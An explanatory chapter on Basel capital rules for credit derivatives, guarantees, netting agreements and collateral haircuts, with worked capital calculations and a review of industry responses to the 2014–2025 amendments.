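A credit derivative pays only after a defined credit event, so its definitions can leave gaps that a guarantee doesn't have. The usual form is the credit default swap, for which the bank pays a regular fee. CRE22 also accepts total return swaps, in which the seller makes up any fall in the loan's value. But if the loan falls from 100 to 90, and the bank records the seller's payment of 10 as income while still valuing the loan at 100, it has overstated its capital and gets no capital relief for the swap.

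The contract must cover three kinds of event:

- failure to pay, with a grace period close to the loan's own;
- bankruptcy, insolvency or an admission that the borrower can't pay its debts;
- a restructuring that forgives or postpones payments and causes the bank a loss.

The cover can't end before the loan's grace period does. Suppose the company misses a payment on the last day of the swap and has 30 days to make it. Without this rule, the swap would expire before the missed payment became a default.

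Some swaps settle in cash: the seller pays the difference between a debt's face value and its value after the credit event. The bank then needs a robust valuation process and a fixed period for obtaining prices. In other swaps, the bank hands over the loan and receives its face value, so the loan agreement must say that nobody may unreasonably withhold consent to the transfer.

The debt used for the valuation often isn't the bank's own loan, since traded bonds are easier to price. CRE22 allows this if the same company owes both debts, the other debt ranks equally with the loan or below it, and a default on one legally triggers a default on the other. The ranking matters because senior debt keeps more of its value. If the swap paid out on a senior bond that recovered 70 per 100 of face value while the bank's loan recovered 40, the bank would receive 30 against a loss of 60. With a junior bond,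 any difference would tend to favour the bank. The same conditions apply to the debt used to decide whether a credit event has happened.

### Who decides that a credit event has occurred

A credit derivative contract must specify who decides whether a credit event has occurred, and the protection seller can't be the only judge. The buyer must also be able to notify the seller of a credit event.

The Basel Committee wrote these tests for contracts between two parties. In 2009 the derivatives industry adopted the Big Bang Protocol, which let panels called Determinations Committees decide whether a credit event had occurred. Supervisors then had to work out whether credit default swaps under the protocol still qualified. The Basel Committee said they did, because a buyer can request a ruling, and so is "not powerless", and the panels are independent of the seller.

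This is a sensible reading of the tests, because a single seller has a harder time influencing a public panel that applies one ruling to every contract than a private negotiation. But the claim of independence is a little too strong, since large dealers sit on the panels and may have sold protection on the company in question. The rule's condition is weaker than independence, and a seller with one vote among several still meets it. The Committee approved the arrangement because of its design and didn't require a record of past rulings, which would have been impossible in 2009.

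### Eligible providers

Governments, public bodies, development banks, banks, securities firms and other prudentially regulated institutions, such as insurers, can all provide protection. The rules for other companies depend on whether national law allows credit ratings:

| Provider | Where ratings are allowed | Where ratings are not allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated company | Any external rating | "Investment grade", with listed securities and no positive correlation with the loan |
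| Borrower's parent, subsidiary or affiliate | Any external rating | No positive correlation with the loan, judged on the whole group |
| Company protecting a securitisation | BBB– or better now, and A– or better when it gave the protection | Same tests as for other loans |

The correlation condition in the right-hand column is stricter than the general test in CRE22, which bars only a "material" positive correlation. Taken literally, it would exclude nearly every protection provider, because a recession weakens most companies together. It is especially hard to apply to a parent company, whose finances usually depend on its subsidiaries. Supervisors therefore have to decide how much correlation to tolerate.

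Every provider must also have a lower risk weight than the borrower, since substitution gives no credit for the double default effect and would otherwise bring no relief. The *ISDA/IIF Public Comment on the Basel Committee's Technical Amendment* (2025), a joint letter from ISDA and the Institute of International Finance, complains that the method in effect assumes a 100% correlation between the defaults of borrower and guarantor. That description is fair, because the bank loses money only if both default. If the borrower always failed when the guarantor did, the bank would lose money exactly as often as the guarantor failed, which is the risk that the guarantor's weight measures. Substitution therefore rests on the most cautious assumption about correlation that the Committee could have made.

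### Calculating the relief

The calculation resembles that of the simple approach for collateral:

Risk-weighted assets = GA × g + (E − GA) × r

GA is the amount of protection the bank may count, g is the provider's risk weight, E is the exposure and r is the borrower's weight. The currency and maturity adjustments reduce GA, and so does a gap in the credit events. For protection on the full 100 from the bank weighted at 30%, the results are as follows:

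| Terms of the protection | Amount counted | Risk-weighted assets | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0 | 100 | 8.00 |
| Four years, same currency, all credit events | 100 | 30 | 2.40 |
| Another currency | 92 | 35.6 | 2.85 |
| Credit derivative without restructuring cover | 60 | 58 | 4.64 |
| Cover for two of the four years | 46.7 | 67.3 | 5.39 |
| All three defects | 25.8 | 82.0 | 6.56 |

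In the last row the bank applies all three reductions: 100 × 0.92 × 0.60 × 0.467 = 25.8. Each defect alone may look tolerable to a bank, but together they remove about three quarters of the relief.

### Derivatives without restructuring cover

A struggling company may persuade its lenders to accept less money or later payment without missing a payment or going bankrupt. If a bank's credit derivative doesn't cover this kind of restructuring, the bank bears the loss itself. CRE22 lets the bank count 60% of the derivative's amount as protection. Buying cover for more than the loan amount doesn't help, because the amount counted can't exceed 60% of the loan.

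The restructuring requirement has been in dispute since the negotiations on Basel II. GlobalCapital's *Basel Leaves Door Open To Drop Restructuring As Credit Event* describes one side's argument that a bank still bears credit risk if it can lose money in a restructuring, and bankers' reply that any serious decline would end in a missed payment or bankruptcy anyway. The Committee settled on partial credit, and GlobalCapital's *Basel Proposes Capital Haircut On Hedged Loans Sans Restructuring Protection* reported the proposed limit of 60%.

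The industry's estimate was close to the Committee's 60%. In the trade report *Isda and BMA propose 35% charge for restructuring risk*, ISDA and the Bond Market Association put the risk of restructuring at 35% of the full default risk, which would have given a credit of 65%. They had pooled reports from rating agencies and dealers, but ISDA's Emmanuelle Sebton admitted that there was "not much data around". The Committee called its 60% an interim figure that it would refine with more data before Basel II took effect, but the figure is still 60%.

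In December 2014, the Basel Committee's *Revisions to the Standardised Approach for credit risk* proposed to stop recognising credit derivatives that do not cover restructuring, and presented this as one of several minor simplifications. But the standard credit default swap on American companies does not cover restructuring, so the change would have removed capital relief from the most widely available contract in the largest market.

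The International Association of Credit Portfolio Managers, which represents banks and other institutions that manage loan portfolios, objected with evidence. IACPM (2015) counted the credit events on corporate swaps since 2005:

| Region | Credit events | Restructurings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | 87 | 1 | 1% |
| Rest of the world | 52 | 16 | 31% |

The letter gave legal reasons for the difference. American bonds and loans usually can't be restructured out of court unless every creditor agrees, and a 1939 statute requires this for many bonds. A lender with a veto can refuse a bad deal and wait for the bankruptcy or missed payment that triggers its swap. American companies also readily file for Chapter 11, which lets a business reorganise under court protection, and a filing counts as a bankruptcy event. The one American exception was ACA, a bond insurer not eligible for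 Chapter 11.

These figures are strong evidence about large American companies with traded debt, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because 52 events is a small sample and many of the European restructurings were bank rescues. A 40% reduction looks far too large for American companies. Outside North America, where the restructuring share is 31%, it looks somewhat cautious but not absurd.

The Committee dropped the outright refusal in its second proposal, in December 2015, but kept the 60% limit. IACPM (2016) welcomed the change and asked for full credit where two conditions held. It had also surveyed 20 international banks, all of which said the resulting 40% reduction didn't match their own view of the risk, though they stood to gain from its removal. CRE22 now exempts loans to companies in terms very close to the association's draft. A bank gets full credit without restructuring cover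 if changing the main terms of the loan needs a 100% vote and the law governing the loan includes a well-established bankruptcy code that lets companies reorganise and settle claims in an orderly way. The sequence of letters and drafts suggests that the legal argument and the default figures persuaded the Committee.

The bank is the only lender on the company's loan of 100, so nobody can change the terms without the bank's consent and the voting condition is easy to meet. Risk-weighted assets would be 58 only if the bankruptcy law didn't meet the required standard. Adding restructuring cover from a standard swap might not help much in that case, because a restructuring triggers the standard contract only if several creditors hold the debt, as the IACPM points out.

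The drawback of the exemption is that a bank whose swap pays only after a missed payment or bankruptcy has a reason to veto a rescue that would have saved the company. The veto protects the bank's capital but may hurt the company's employees and other creditors.

### Baskets and payment thresholds

A first-to-default swap covers a basket of borrowers, pays out when the first one defaults and then ends. Other versions pay out on the second or a later default. The Basel Committee used to recognise these contracts, but since the 2017 revision they have given banks no capital relief. The Committee had explained in 2014 that the correlation among the borrowers in a basket is difficult to estimate.

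The swap's coverage depends heavily on that correlation. Suppose a basket holds five equal loans, each with a 2% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, two or more occur only 0.4% of the time, and the swap covers 96% of the defaults the bank can expect. If the five borrowers always default together, the swap pays for one loan out of five and covers 20%.

Refusing all credit goes further than this uncertainty requires. A first-to-default swap will pay for one loan in the basket whatever the correlation. The Committee could therefore have kept some relief for a single loan, such as the one with the lowest capital requirement, but it chose the simpler rule. A bank that sells such a swap must still hold capital for it.

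Under some protection contracts, the provider pays nothing if the loss is below a set threshold. The bank then bears the first part of any loss, and CRE22 gives that part a risk weight of 1250%. Because the minimum capital requirement is 8% of risk-weighted assets, and 8% of 1250% is 100%, the bank must hold capital equal to that whole part.

If the provider pays only for losses above 2, risk-weighted assets are 2 × 1250% + 98 × 30%, or 54.4, and required capital is 4.35 instead of 2.40. At a threshold of about 5.7, risk-weighted assets reach 100 and the protection gives no capital relief. Before the 2017 revision, banks deducted the threshold amount from their capital. Deduction uses as much capital as the 1250% weight at the 8% minimum, but less once buffers are included.

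The high weight makes most sense for a large pool of loans, where a few small losses are almost certain. It is harsh for a single loan, because the bank loses the 2 only if the company defaults. If a default costs 40% of the loan, the bank loses 2 with a threshold of 2, but 0.8 if 2 of the loan is uncovered and losses are shared proportionally. The threshold makes the loss 2.5 times as large but the risk-weighted assets 12.5 times as large.

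### The October 2025 amendment

The bank knows how much the company owes on a loan of 100, but it can't know in advance how much a customer will owe on a derivative. An interest-rate swap with no value today might be worth 10 or 30 to the bank when the customer defaults. A guarantee or credit derivative with a fixed or capped payout may therefore not cover the full amount owed.

CRE51, the chapter on counterparty credit risk, did not explicitly cover this kind of protection. The Basel Committee's *Hedging of counterparty credit risk exposures* (2024) explains that banks could use ordinary substitution and report no remaining exposure to the customer. A bank with the same amount of cash collateral had to report some exposure, because collateral can never reduce exposure to zero under the standard formula.

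The final amendment, in the Basel Committee's *Hedging of counterparty credit risk exposures* (2025), removes this difference. The bank calculates its exposure to the customer twice, once without the protection and once as if the protection were cash collateral. The second figure is the unprotected part of the exposure and keeps the customer's risk weight. The rest of the first figure is the protected part and takes the protection provider's risk weight.

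For a customer that exchanges no margin, the standard formula is:

Exposure = 1.4 × (max{V − C, 0} + m × A)

m = min{1, 0.05 + 0.95 × exp[(V − C) ÷ (1.9 × A)]}

V is the derivative's current value to the bank, C is the collateral, and A is an add-on for how much V could rise. The multiplier m shrinks as collateral grows but never falls below 5%.

In the Committee's example, V is 0 and A is 10, so the exposure is 14 without protection. The bank buys a credit default swap of 14. Treated as cash, it reduces m to 50.47%, which leaves 7.07 unprotected and 6.93 protected. If the customer's weight is 100% and the provider's is 30%, the results are:

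| Protection | Unprotected | Protected | Risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.00 | 0 | 14.0 |
| Swap of 14, old treatment | 0 | 14.00 | 4.2 |
| Swap of 14, new treatment | 7.07 | 6.93 | 9.1 |
| Swap of 28, new treatment | 3.75 | 10.25 | 6.8 |
| Unlimited protection | 0 | 14.00 | 4.2 |

If the contract covers only half of any loss, up to the same cap of 14, the unprotected part rises to 8.87. The amendment doesn't affect protection on ordinary loans or securitisations, or on repos and similar deals where banks model the exposure themselves. Committee members have agreed to apply it by 1 November 2028.

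### The industry's objections

Banking associations argued that the old treatment was already conservative enough. The European Banking Federation's *EBF Response to the Consultation by the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision* (2025) urged the Committee to abandon the amendment and let supervisors monitor any remaining exposure. The Committee had accepted a similar solution in 2001, when it replaced the *w* charge with supervisory review, but this time it refused. The objection also confuses two risks. Substitution overstates the risk that the provider fails along with the customer, but that doesn't show the protection will be large enough.

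ISDA and IIF calculated that the amendment would cut the relief by more than half when the protection equals the whole exposure. The saving in the table falls accordingly, from 9.8 to 4.9. In the Committee's example, the relief falls by the same proportion whatever the two risk weights are. ISDA and IIF also warned that banks would have to run their exposure calculations twice, at considerable cost for large portfolios, and might buy less protection as a result. The Canadian Bankers Association (CBA, 2025) objected to the procedure too, saying that so significant a policy change should not be made through a technical amendment. The objection has merit, because the Basel Committee's *Technical Amendment* (2025) defines such amendments as changes "that are not substantial in nature".

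The associations did win one important change. The 2024 proposal had a second limit, under which protection could never reduce the exposure by more than the protection's maximum payout. The European Banking Federation gave the example of a derivative already worth 20, with an add-on of 10 and an exposure of 42, which it considered more typical of what banks hedge. Protection of 30 would have left 12 unprotected under the proposal, but only 8.56 if treated purely as cash. The Committee removed the limit to simplify the calculation.

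Without that limit, the amendment can give more relief than the treatment it replaces. Ordinary substitution would also have left 12 unprotected in this example. At the same risk weights as before, risk-weighted assets fall from 21 under the old treatment to 18.6 under the new one, and the bank gets credit for 33.44 of protection from a contract that can pay at most 30. This happens because the formula multiplies by 1.4, so removing 1 of current value removes 1.4 of exposure. Cash collateral has the same effect, so the result is consistent, but it is odd for a change meant to deal with protection that might be too small. For this derivative, the new treatment is stricter only when the protection exceeds about 35.

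The Committee rejected the request to drop the maturity adjustment. In an example from ISDA and IIF, a bank buys protection through a swap of 14 that lasts two years, while its longest derivative with the customer lasts five. The bank may count only 5.16 of the swap, which leaves less than a quarter of the exposure protected. ISDA and IIF add that one small long-dated contract can set the maturity for the bank's whole exposure to that customer, and they suggest using an average weighted by size. That would reflect the risk better, but a bank could lower the average by adding short contracts.

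The most serious warning comes from the CBA, which expects the amendment to push banks towards unlimited protection, which still gets full substitution. That would move extreme losses from one financial institution to another. The CBA adds that a provider's own capital requirement might not rise when it raises or removes the cap on what it promises to pay. The Basel Committee says that it and national supervisors will watch for banks that use unlimited protection to avoid the new calculation, and will monitor how sellers measure their exposure.

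The US campaign group Better Markets (2025) supported the amendment but thought the underlying exposure figures were too low. It cited Credit Suisse, which had forecast a potential exposure of about $500 million to the investment firm Archegos but lost more than $5 billion when Archegos failed. Splitting an exposure accurately into protected and unprotected parts is of little use if the estimated total is a tenth of what the bank could lose.

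## Recognising netting agreements

Under a netting agreement, the bank's protection is the money it owes the counterparty, so the agreement needs no guarantor or pledged asset. The agreement protects the bank only if the insolvency court lets the bank subtract that debt from its claim on the counterparty.

### How close-out netting works

Suppose a bank has two swaps with a dealer. If both ended today, the dealer would owe the bank 30 on the first, and the bank would owe the dealer 25 on the second. Then the dealer fails, and its ordinary creditors eventually get back 40% of what it owes them.

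With close-out netting, the bank ends both swaps, values them and combines the results into one claim of 5. It recovers 2 and loses 3.

Without netting, the insolvency administrator, who runs the failed firm for its creditors, can treat each swap separately. The administrator keeps the second swap, which is profitable for the dealer, and collects 25 from the bank, but rejects the first and leaves the bank to claim its 30 alongside the other creditors. The bank recovers 12 and loses 18, six times its loss with netting. Lawyers call this cherry-picking. If the administrator can do it, the netting agreement gives no protection, and a bank that held capital against an exposure of 5 was exposed to 30.

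Privately traded derivatives had a gross market value of $22.8 trillion at the end of 2025, according to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026), which uses data from the Bank for International Settlements. Netting reduced the exposure to $3.4 trillion, before counting any collateral. The $19.4 trillion reduction counts only because lawyers expect courts to enforce the netting agreements.

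### Conditions for recognition

For repos and securities lending, the Basel Committee recognises netting separately for each counterparty. The agreement must:

- let the bank promptly end and close out every transaction under it when the counterparty defaults, including in insolvency;
- combine all gains and losses, and the value of any collateral, into a single sum that one side owes the other;
- allow the bank to sell the collateral or set it off promptly after the default;
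- make all these rights enforceable in each relevant jurisdiction, whether or not the counterparty is insolvent.

The parties can satisfy the first three conditions by drafting the contract properly, but they cannot control the fourth, because a country's insolvency law can override the contract.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets a parallel rule for derivatives in CRE52, the chapter on measuring derivative exposures. The rule allows any legally valid form of two-party netting, including novation, which merges each new payment obligation with existing ones for the same currency and date. Novation avoids cherry-picking for those payments because the separate obligations no longer exist.

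A bank can also net repos in its banking book against repos in its trading book, if it revalues all of them daily and the collateral would be eligible in the banking book.

### Legal opinions and national laws

Banks around the world rely on shared legal opinions and rarely investigate every country's insolvency law alone. ISDA, the derivatives dealers' association, commissions these opinions from local law firms, which assess whether its standard contract would remain enforceable if one party became insolvent. ISDA has also drafted a model netting act for governments to copy.

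ISDA (2018) maintains a list that, in May 2026, showed 76 jurisdictions with netting laws and 13 considering them. A statute isn't always necessary. English law generally accepts netting without one, and banks rely on the legal opinions for the Netherlands and Hong Kong, which have no specific netting statute. A statute may also cover only part of a country, as in Qatar, where it applies only in the financial centre.

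In February 2025, Saudi Arabia's central bank issued netting regulations that closely follow the model act, making the country the last member of the Group of Twenty to recognise close-out netting. In June, ISDA (2025) published two opinions by a Riyadh law firm, one on ISDA's standard contract and one on the contract for Islamic derivatives. If the two swaps above had been between a London bank and a Saudi bank, the London bank could have cut its current exposure from 30 to 5 that summer without any change to the swaps.

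The February regulations applied only if the central bank supervised at least one of the parties. A London bank trading with a Saudi investment manager therefore had to wait for separate rules from Saudi Arabia's securities regulator, which came in July. ISDA extended its opinions to cover them in November, according to Mondo Visione's *ISDA Extends Saudi Arabia Netting Opinions* (2025).

A legal opinion is a prediction about what a court will do. ISDA campaigns for netting. New laws such as Saudi Arabia's have not yet been tested by the failure of a large dealer. Sharing opinions saves banks money, but if one is wrong, every bank that relied on it will be short of capital at the same time. The law also keeps changing, and ISDA's *Recently Updated Opinions* lists new versions for Singapore and Nigeria within two days of each other in July 2026.

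### Netting loans against deposits

The company that borrows 100 may also have 60 on deposit with the bank. The bank can calculate its capital requirement on the difference if it meets four conditions. It must have a well-founded legal basis for concluding that it can enforce the netting in each relevant jurisdiction, even if the company is insolvent. It must be able to identify at any time which of the company's loans and deposits the agreement covers. It must monitor and control roll-off risk, here the risk that the deposit ends before the company repays the loan. It must also monitor and control the exposure on a net basis, so that if the deposit falls to 20, its credit officers see an exposure of 80.

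The deposit counts as cash collateral, so the haircut is zero unless the currencies differ, and the usual maturity adjustment applies:

| Deposit of 60 | Amount counted | Exposure | Required capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same currency, fixed for four years | 60.0 | 40.0 | 3.20 |
| Another currency, fixed for four years | 55.2 | 44.8 | 3.58 |
| Same currency, fixed for two years | 28.0 | 72.0 | 5.76 |
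| Same currency, withdrawable at any time | 0 | 100.0 | 8.00 |

The currency haircut is 8% because netting uses a ten-day holding period with daily revaluation. If the company pledged the same foreign deposit as collateral for a secured loan, the haircut would be 11.3%. The difference is hard to justify, because the bank has nothing to sell in either case.

The last row limits the rule's usefulness, because most companies keep their cash where they can withdraw it, and a company that could lock up 60 for four years would usually borrow less instead. A company in trouble tends to spend its cash before it stops paying its lenders, which is a reason to give no credit even though the bank could set off whatever was in the account on the day of default.

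### The formula for repos and securities lending

Banks and dealers often lend securities to each other in both directions, under one master agreement. The 2001 proposal would have calculated capital for each trade separately. Firms replied that they managed these deals as a portfolio for each counterparty, and that the proposal would require more capital than the risk justified. In September 2001 the Basel Committee said it was looking for a way to reflect this. The current formula for banks that use the standard haircuts is:

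E* = max{0, ΣE − ΣC + 0.4 × net exposure + 0.6 × gross exposure ÷ √N + Σ(Efx × Hfx)}

The terms are:

- ΣE is the value of all the cash and securities the bank has lent, sold under a repo or posted.
- ΣC is the value of all the cash and securities it has received.
- Net exposure is the bank's position in each security multiplied by its haircut, with securities lent counted as positive and securities received as negative. The bank adds these up and drops any minus sign from the total.
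- Gross exposure is the same sum with every item counted as positive.
- N is the number of different security issues, leaving out any position worth less than a tenth of the largest.
- Efx is the net position in each currency other than the settlement currency, and Hfx is the currency haircut.

A footnote in *Capital Adequacy Requirements (CAR)* (2026), the guideline from Canada's bank supervisor, OSFI, shows that this formula was developed from the one for a single secured loan, which adds the full haircuts to the difference between E and C. If a bank lends cash against one security in the same currency, net and gross exposure are equal and N is 1, so the two formulas give the same result.

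The net term allows for price moves that affect the whole market. If interest rates fall, the bonds the bank has lent become more expensive to replace, but the bonds it holds as collateral also gain value, which partly offsets the increase. The gross term allows for news about a single issuer. A takeover bid may raise the price of the bonds the bank has lent, while the bonds it holds fall because their issuer has lost a big customer. The gross term therefore adds these positions together instead of subtracting one from the other. CRE22 does not explain why 40% of the allowance goes to common moves and 60% to issuer-specific ones.

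### A worked example

A bank lends 100 of AAA government bonds and receives 98 in cash. In a second trade with the same counterparty, it lends 97 in cash and receives 100 of AA company bonds. The ten-day haircuts are 2% for the government bonds and 6% for the company bonds, which scale to 1.41% and 4.24% for the five-day holding period used for repos. Both trades are in the same currency.

| Part of the formula | Calculation | Result |
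|---|---|---|
| Lent minus received | (100 + 97) − (98 + 100) | −1.00 |
| Common price moves | 0.4 × (4.24 − 1.41) | 1.13 |
| Issuer-specific price moves | 0.6 × (4.24 + 1.41) ÷ √2 | 2.40 |
| Netted exposure | | 2.53 |

Without netting, the first trade has an exposure of 3.414 and the second 1.243, for a total of 4.66. If the counterparty has a risk weight of 100%, netting reduces the capital requirement from 0.37 to 0.20.

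The older formula, which *Basel III Capital Rules* (Jerram, 2018) set out for repo dealers, would also have given 4.66. It added the haircuts on different securities in full, so netting helped only if one trade had surplus collateral or the bank had both lent and received the same security. In March 2026, US regulators proposed replacing their version of the older formula with the Basel formula. ISLA Americas (2026), which represents securities lenders, supports the change and wants banks to be able to use the Basel formula as soon as the regulators adopt it.

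The association also objects to how the US proposal defines the securities a bank has posted. The proposal appears to count them as part of the exposure even when a custodian holds them out of reach of the counterparty's creditors, in which case the bank would get them back even if the counterparty failed. The objection is sound as long as courts uphold the segregation.

Netting can increase the exposure. If the bank had built up the same two positions through more than 5,000 small trades, the 20-day holding period for such large netting sets would double the haircuts and raise the netted exposure to 6.06. CRE22 lets a bank ignore a netting agreement and calculate each trade separately, which on a literal reading would return the exposure to 4.66.

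ISLA Americas wants US regulators to drop the 5,000-trade limit. The regulators adopted it in 2013 because many firms had been slow to close out such trades during the financial crisis. The association argues that technology has improved since then and that closing out usually requires only a sale of securities. The number of trades is a poor guide in this example, because the bank ends up with two positions however many trades it made. But large sets can still take time to reconcile, so a limit based on the number and size of the remaining positions would be better than no limit.

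### What the square root assumes

Dividing by the square root of N assumes that issuers' separate price moves are independent and so partly offset one another. If a bank has N positions of equal risk, their typical combined move is √N times the move of one position, not N times. The Committee uses the same reasoning to scale haircuts over time, with days in place of issuers.

The result is exact only when the positions are equally risky. In the worked example, the two haircut amounts are 1.41 and 4.24. If they moved independently, their combined size would be the square root of 1.41² + 4.24², or 4.47, but the formula gives 4.00. When every position counts towards N, the formula never exceeds the exact figure.

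N also counts issues of securities, not issuers. If the 100 of company bonds consisted of ten equal issues from the same company, N would rise from 2 to 11 and the exposure would fall from 2.53 to 1.15, although bad news about the company would lower the value of all ten. With eleven equal issues, each would be worth less than a tenth of the government bond position, so none would count towards N. N would then be 1 and the exposure would rise to 3.53.

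The one-tenth cutoff causes a different problem for lenders of government bonds. Suppose a bank lends 100 of Treasury bills and 5 of main-index shares in each of 20 companies. The shares carry nearly all the risk, but none of them counts towards N because each position is less than a tenth of the Treasury position. The issuer-specific part of the exposure is therefore 8.70, when it would be 1.90 if all the positions counted.

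ISLA Americas suggests either ignoring zero-weighted government bonds when applying the cutoff or comparing positions after multiplying them by their haircuts. It bases this on the standard formula for portfolio variance, in which a position's contribution depends on both its size and its volatility. The second suggestion follows more directly from that formula and would also work for other large, stable positions. But neither would stop a bank from counting ten bonds from one company as ten independent risks.

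The independence assumption matters most for a large, balanced book. Suppose a bank has lent a hedge fund 50 issues of AA company bonds and holds 50 others from it. Each issue is worth 2 and has a ten-day haircut of 6%. The net term is zero and N is 100, so the exposure is 0.51 on 200 of securities. If the issuer-specific moves all went against the bank, the exposure would be 5.09. Something close to this can happen when several funds hold similar positions, because one fund's failure may force the others to sell the bonds the bank holds and buy back the ones it has lent.

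The net term has its own weakness in a crisis, when investors often sell company bonds and buy government bonds, moving their prices in opposite directions. In the worked example, the bank has lent government bonds and holds company bonds, so both moves would hurt it. If each price moved by its full five-day haircut, the bank would lose 4.66, which equals the exposure it would have reported without netting.

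## How the haircuts were set, how they held up and how banks exploited the rules

The capital figures for the company's loan are reliable only if the haircuts are the right size. If the AA-rated bonds lose 10% of their value in the 20 business days allowed for a sale, a haircut of 5.66% won't cover the loss. The right size depends on how rare a fall the rules are meant to cover and which years of price data the estimate uses.

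### From the 99th percentile to expected shortfall

Basel II let some banks estimate their own haircuts. The Basel Committee told them to use the one-tailed 99th percentile of price moves, meaning that prices would move against the bank by more than that in only one period out of 100.

In December 2014 the Basel Committee proposed new standard haircuts for shares and company bonds, based on expected shortfall at the 97.5th percentile, which is the average of the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

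Suppose a bank has prices for two securities over 200 ten-day periods. Two of those periods are 1% of the total, and five are 2.5%.

| Security | Five largest falls | 99th percentile | 97.5% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12%, 11%, 10%, 9%, 8% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 28%, 25%, 10%, 9%, 8% | 10% | 16% |

Each security fell by more than 10% only twice, so both have the same 99th percentile. The percentile ignores the size of those two falls, whereas expected shortfall takes it into account. The choice of measure matters most for securities whose prices are usually stable but occasionally collapse. If price moves follow a normal distribution, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations.

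The new haircuts are now in force. They compare with the Basel II figures as follows, in per cent for a ten-day holding period:

| Collateral | Basel II | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Main-index shares and gold | 15 | 20 |
| Other listed shares | 25 | 30 |
| Company bonds, AAA to AA–, over 1 and up to 3 years | 4 | 3 |
| The same, over 3 and up to 5 years | 4 | 4 |
| The same, over 5 and up to 10 years | 8 | 6 |
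| The same, over 10 years | 8 | 12 |
| Company bonds, A+ to BBB–, over 10 years | 12 | 20 |
| Government bonds, AAA to AA–, over 5 years | 4 | 4 |

The Committee raised the haircuts on shares and the longest company bonds, but lowered some haircuts on shorter bonds because it now had more maturity bands. It said the old figures no longer reflected the volatility of certain instruments. It named the new measure but not the price data behind it, so outsiders can't tell how much of the increase came from the measure and how much from including more turbulent years.

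Government bonds kept their old haircuts because the Committee left them to a separate review of sovereign risk, which ended in 2017 without agreement on any change. The 4% haircut on a 30-year government bond therefore dates from 2004.

### Why banks lost the right to estimate their own haircuts

A bank that wanted to use its own haircuts under Basel II needed its supervisor's permission and at least one year of price data. It had to update the data at least every three months and use the estimates in its daily risk management. Its internal auditors had to review the system regularly. The bank could estimate one haircut for each type of bond rated BBB– or better, but had to estimate a separate haircut for each share.

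The weakness of this method was the one-year minimum. A bank that used only the past year's prices in early 2007 would have seen only calm markets. *Securitized banking and the run on repo* (Gorton and Metrick, 2012) includes figures for the VIX, which uses option prices to measure the volatility investors expect in the main US share index. The VIX averaged 13% in the first half of 2007 and 34% in 2008, and peaked at 81%. For a share that moved exactly like the share index, those volatilities imply ten-day haircuts of about 6%, 16% and 37% at the 99th percentile. An estimate based on past prices would have reached the higher figures only after losses had begun.

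Basel II addressed part of this problem. It required banks to adjust for illiquid collateral and to run stress tests where historical data might understate the risk, as with a pegged currency. A supervisor could also order a bank to use a shorter data period after a surge in volatility. The shorter period would have made the haircuts more accurate but also raised them faster in a crisis.

For repos, banks with approved market-risk models could instead estimate the possible loss on a whole portfolio with a value-at-risk model, which gives the loss that the portfolio should exceed on only a small share of days. The bank tested the model against actual results for 20 counterparties over 250 days, or 5,000 observations. An accurate 99% model would be wrong about 50 times. The Basel Committee imposed no penalty for up to 99 errors. Some tolerance was reasonable, because one bad day can produce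 errors for many counterparties at once. But even for 200 or more errors, at least four times the expected number, the Committee multiplied the modelled part of the exposure by only 1.33.

The Basel Committee proposed ending both options under the standardised approach for two main reasons. The range of methods was needlessly complex and let banks cherry-pick. Internal estimates also conflicted with the Committee's principle that a standardised method should rely on objective, easily verified figures set by regulators, and that banks should not need a supervisor's approval to use it.

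In *Comments on the second consultative document on revisions to the standardized approach* (2016), four industry associations (IIF, GFMA, ISDA and IACPM) defended the portfolio models rather than banks' own haircuts on single securities. They argued that a model of how likely borrowers are to default has a different purpose from a model of how market prices affect an exposure. A trading firm that lends little may have good reason to build only the second kind, and would have less incentive to invest in it if it no longer reduced capital requirements. They estimated that the Committee's new netting formula gave exposures seven to ten times as large as a simple value-at-risk model did, down from 25 to 30 times under the old formula.

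The point about different purposes is sound, but it doesn't address the complaint about cherry-picking. A bank that is allowed to choose between a model and a table will tend to use whichever gives the lower figure. The Committee went ahead with the change.

The associations also thought the new haircuts on shares were too high. They cited a study by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, in which market haircuts for securities financing averaged 13.8% for main-index shares and 17.5% for others. The Committee's ten-day haircuts were 20% and 30%, but for a repo, which is a form of securities financing, they scale down to 14.1% and 21.2%, so the main-index haircut almost matches the market's.

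The associations' best evidence concerned company bonds rated below BBB–, which the rules exclude. They looked at prices from 2007 onwards for two large funds that hold such bonds. Among the ten-day periods in which prices fell, the 99th percentile was a fall of about 12%. They proposed a haircut of 25%, roughly twice that. But a fund holds hundreds of bonds, while a borrower may pledge bonds from a single issuer, and those bonds could lose half their value in a day if the issuer got into trouble. The Committee continued to exclude bonds rated below BBB–.

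### What lenders demanded in the financial crisis

The crisis of 2007 to 2009 is the best test of the Basel haircuts, but an indirect one, because researchers have data on the haircuts that lenders demanded, which reflect feared rather than actual losses.

Gorton and Metrick found, in data from the repo market between dealers, that the average haircut on nine kinds of collateral, excluding US government bonds, rose from zero in early 2007 to nearly 50% in late 2008. They called this a run on repo, because a higher haircut has the same effect as a depositor withdrawing money. If banks fund $10 trillion of securities with no haircut and lenders then ask for a 20% haircut, the banks must find $2 trillion elsewhere.

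The average hides large differences between assets. The table sets some of their figures beside the Basel haircuts for a repo on an AA-rated security with eight years left, all in per cent:

| Collateral | Market, first half of 2007 | Market, 2008 average | Basel II | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company bonds, AA to AAA | 0 | 0.9 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| Securities backed by car, card and student loans, A to AAA | 0 | 9.5 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
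| Securities backed by mortgages, AA to AAA | 0 | 17.1 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Collateralised loan obligations, AA to AAA | 0 | 18.7 | 5.7 | 11.3 |
| Collateralised debt obligations, AA to AAA | 0 | 53.5 | 5.7 | Often ineligible |

Collateralised loan obligations are securities backed by company loans. Collateralised debt obligations repackage various debts, often other securitisations. Basel II gave all of these the same haircut as an ordinary company bond with the same rating and maturity. That haircut was far too small for the repackaged debt, though more than enough for company bonds in this market. The Committee has since excluded securitisations of other securitisations as collateral and doubled the haircut on eight-year AA securitisations to 11.3%, which is still below what dealers asked for mortgage securities in an average month of 2008.

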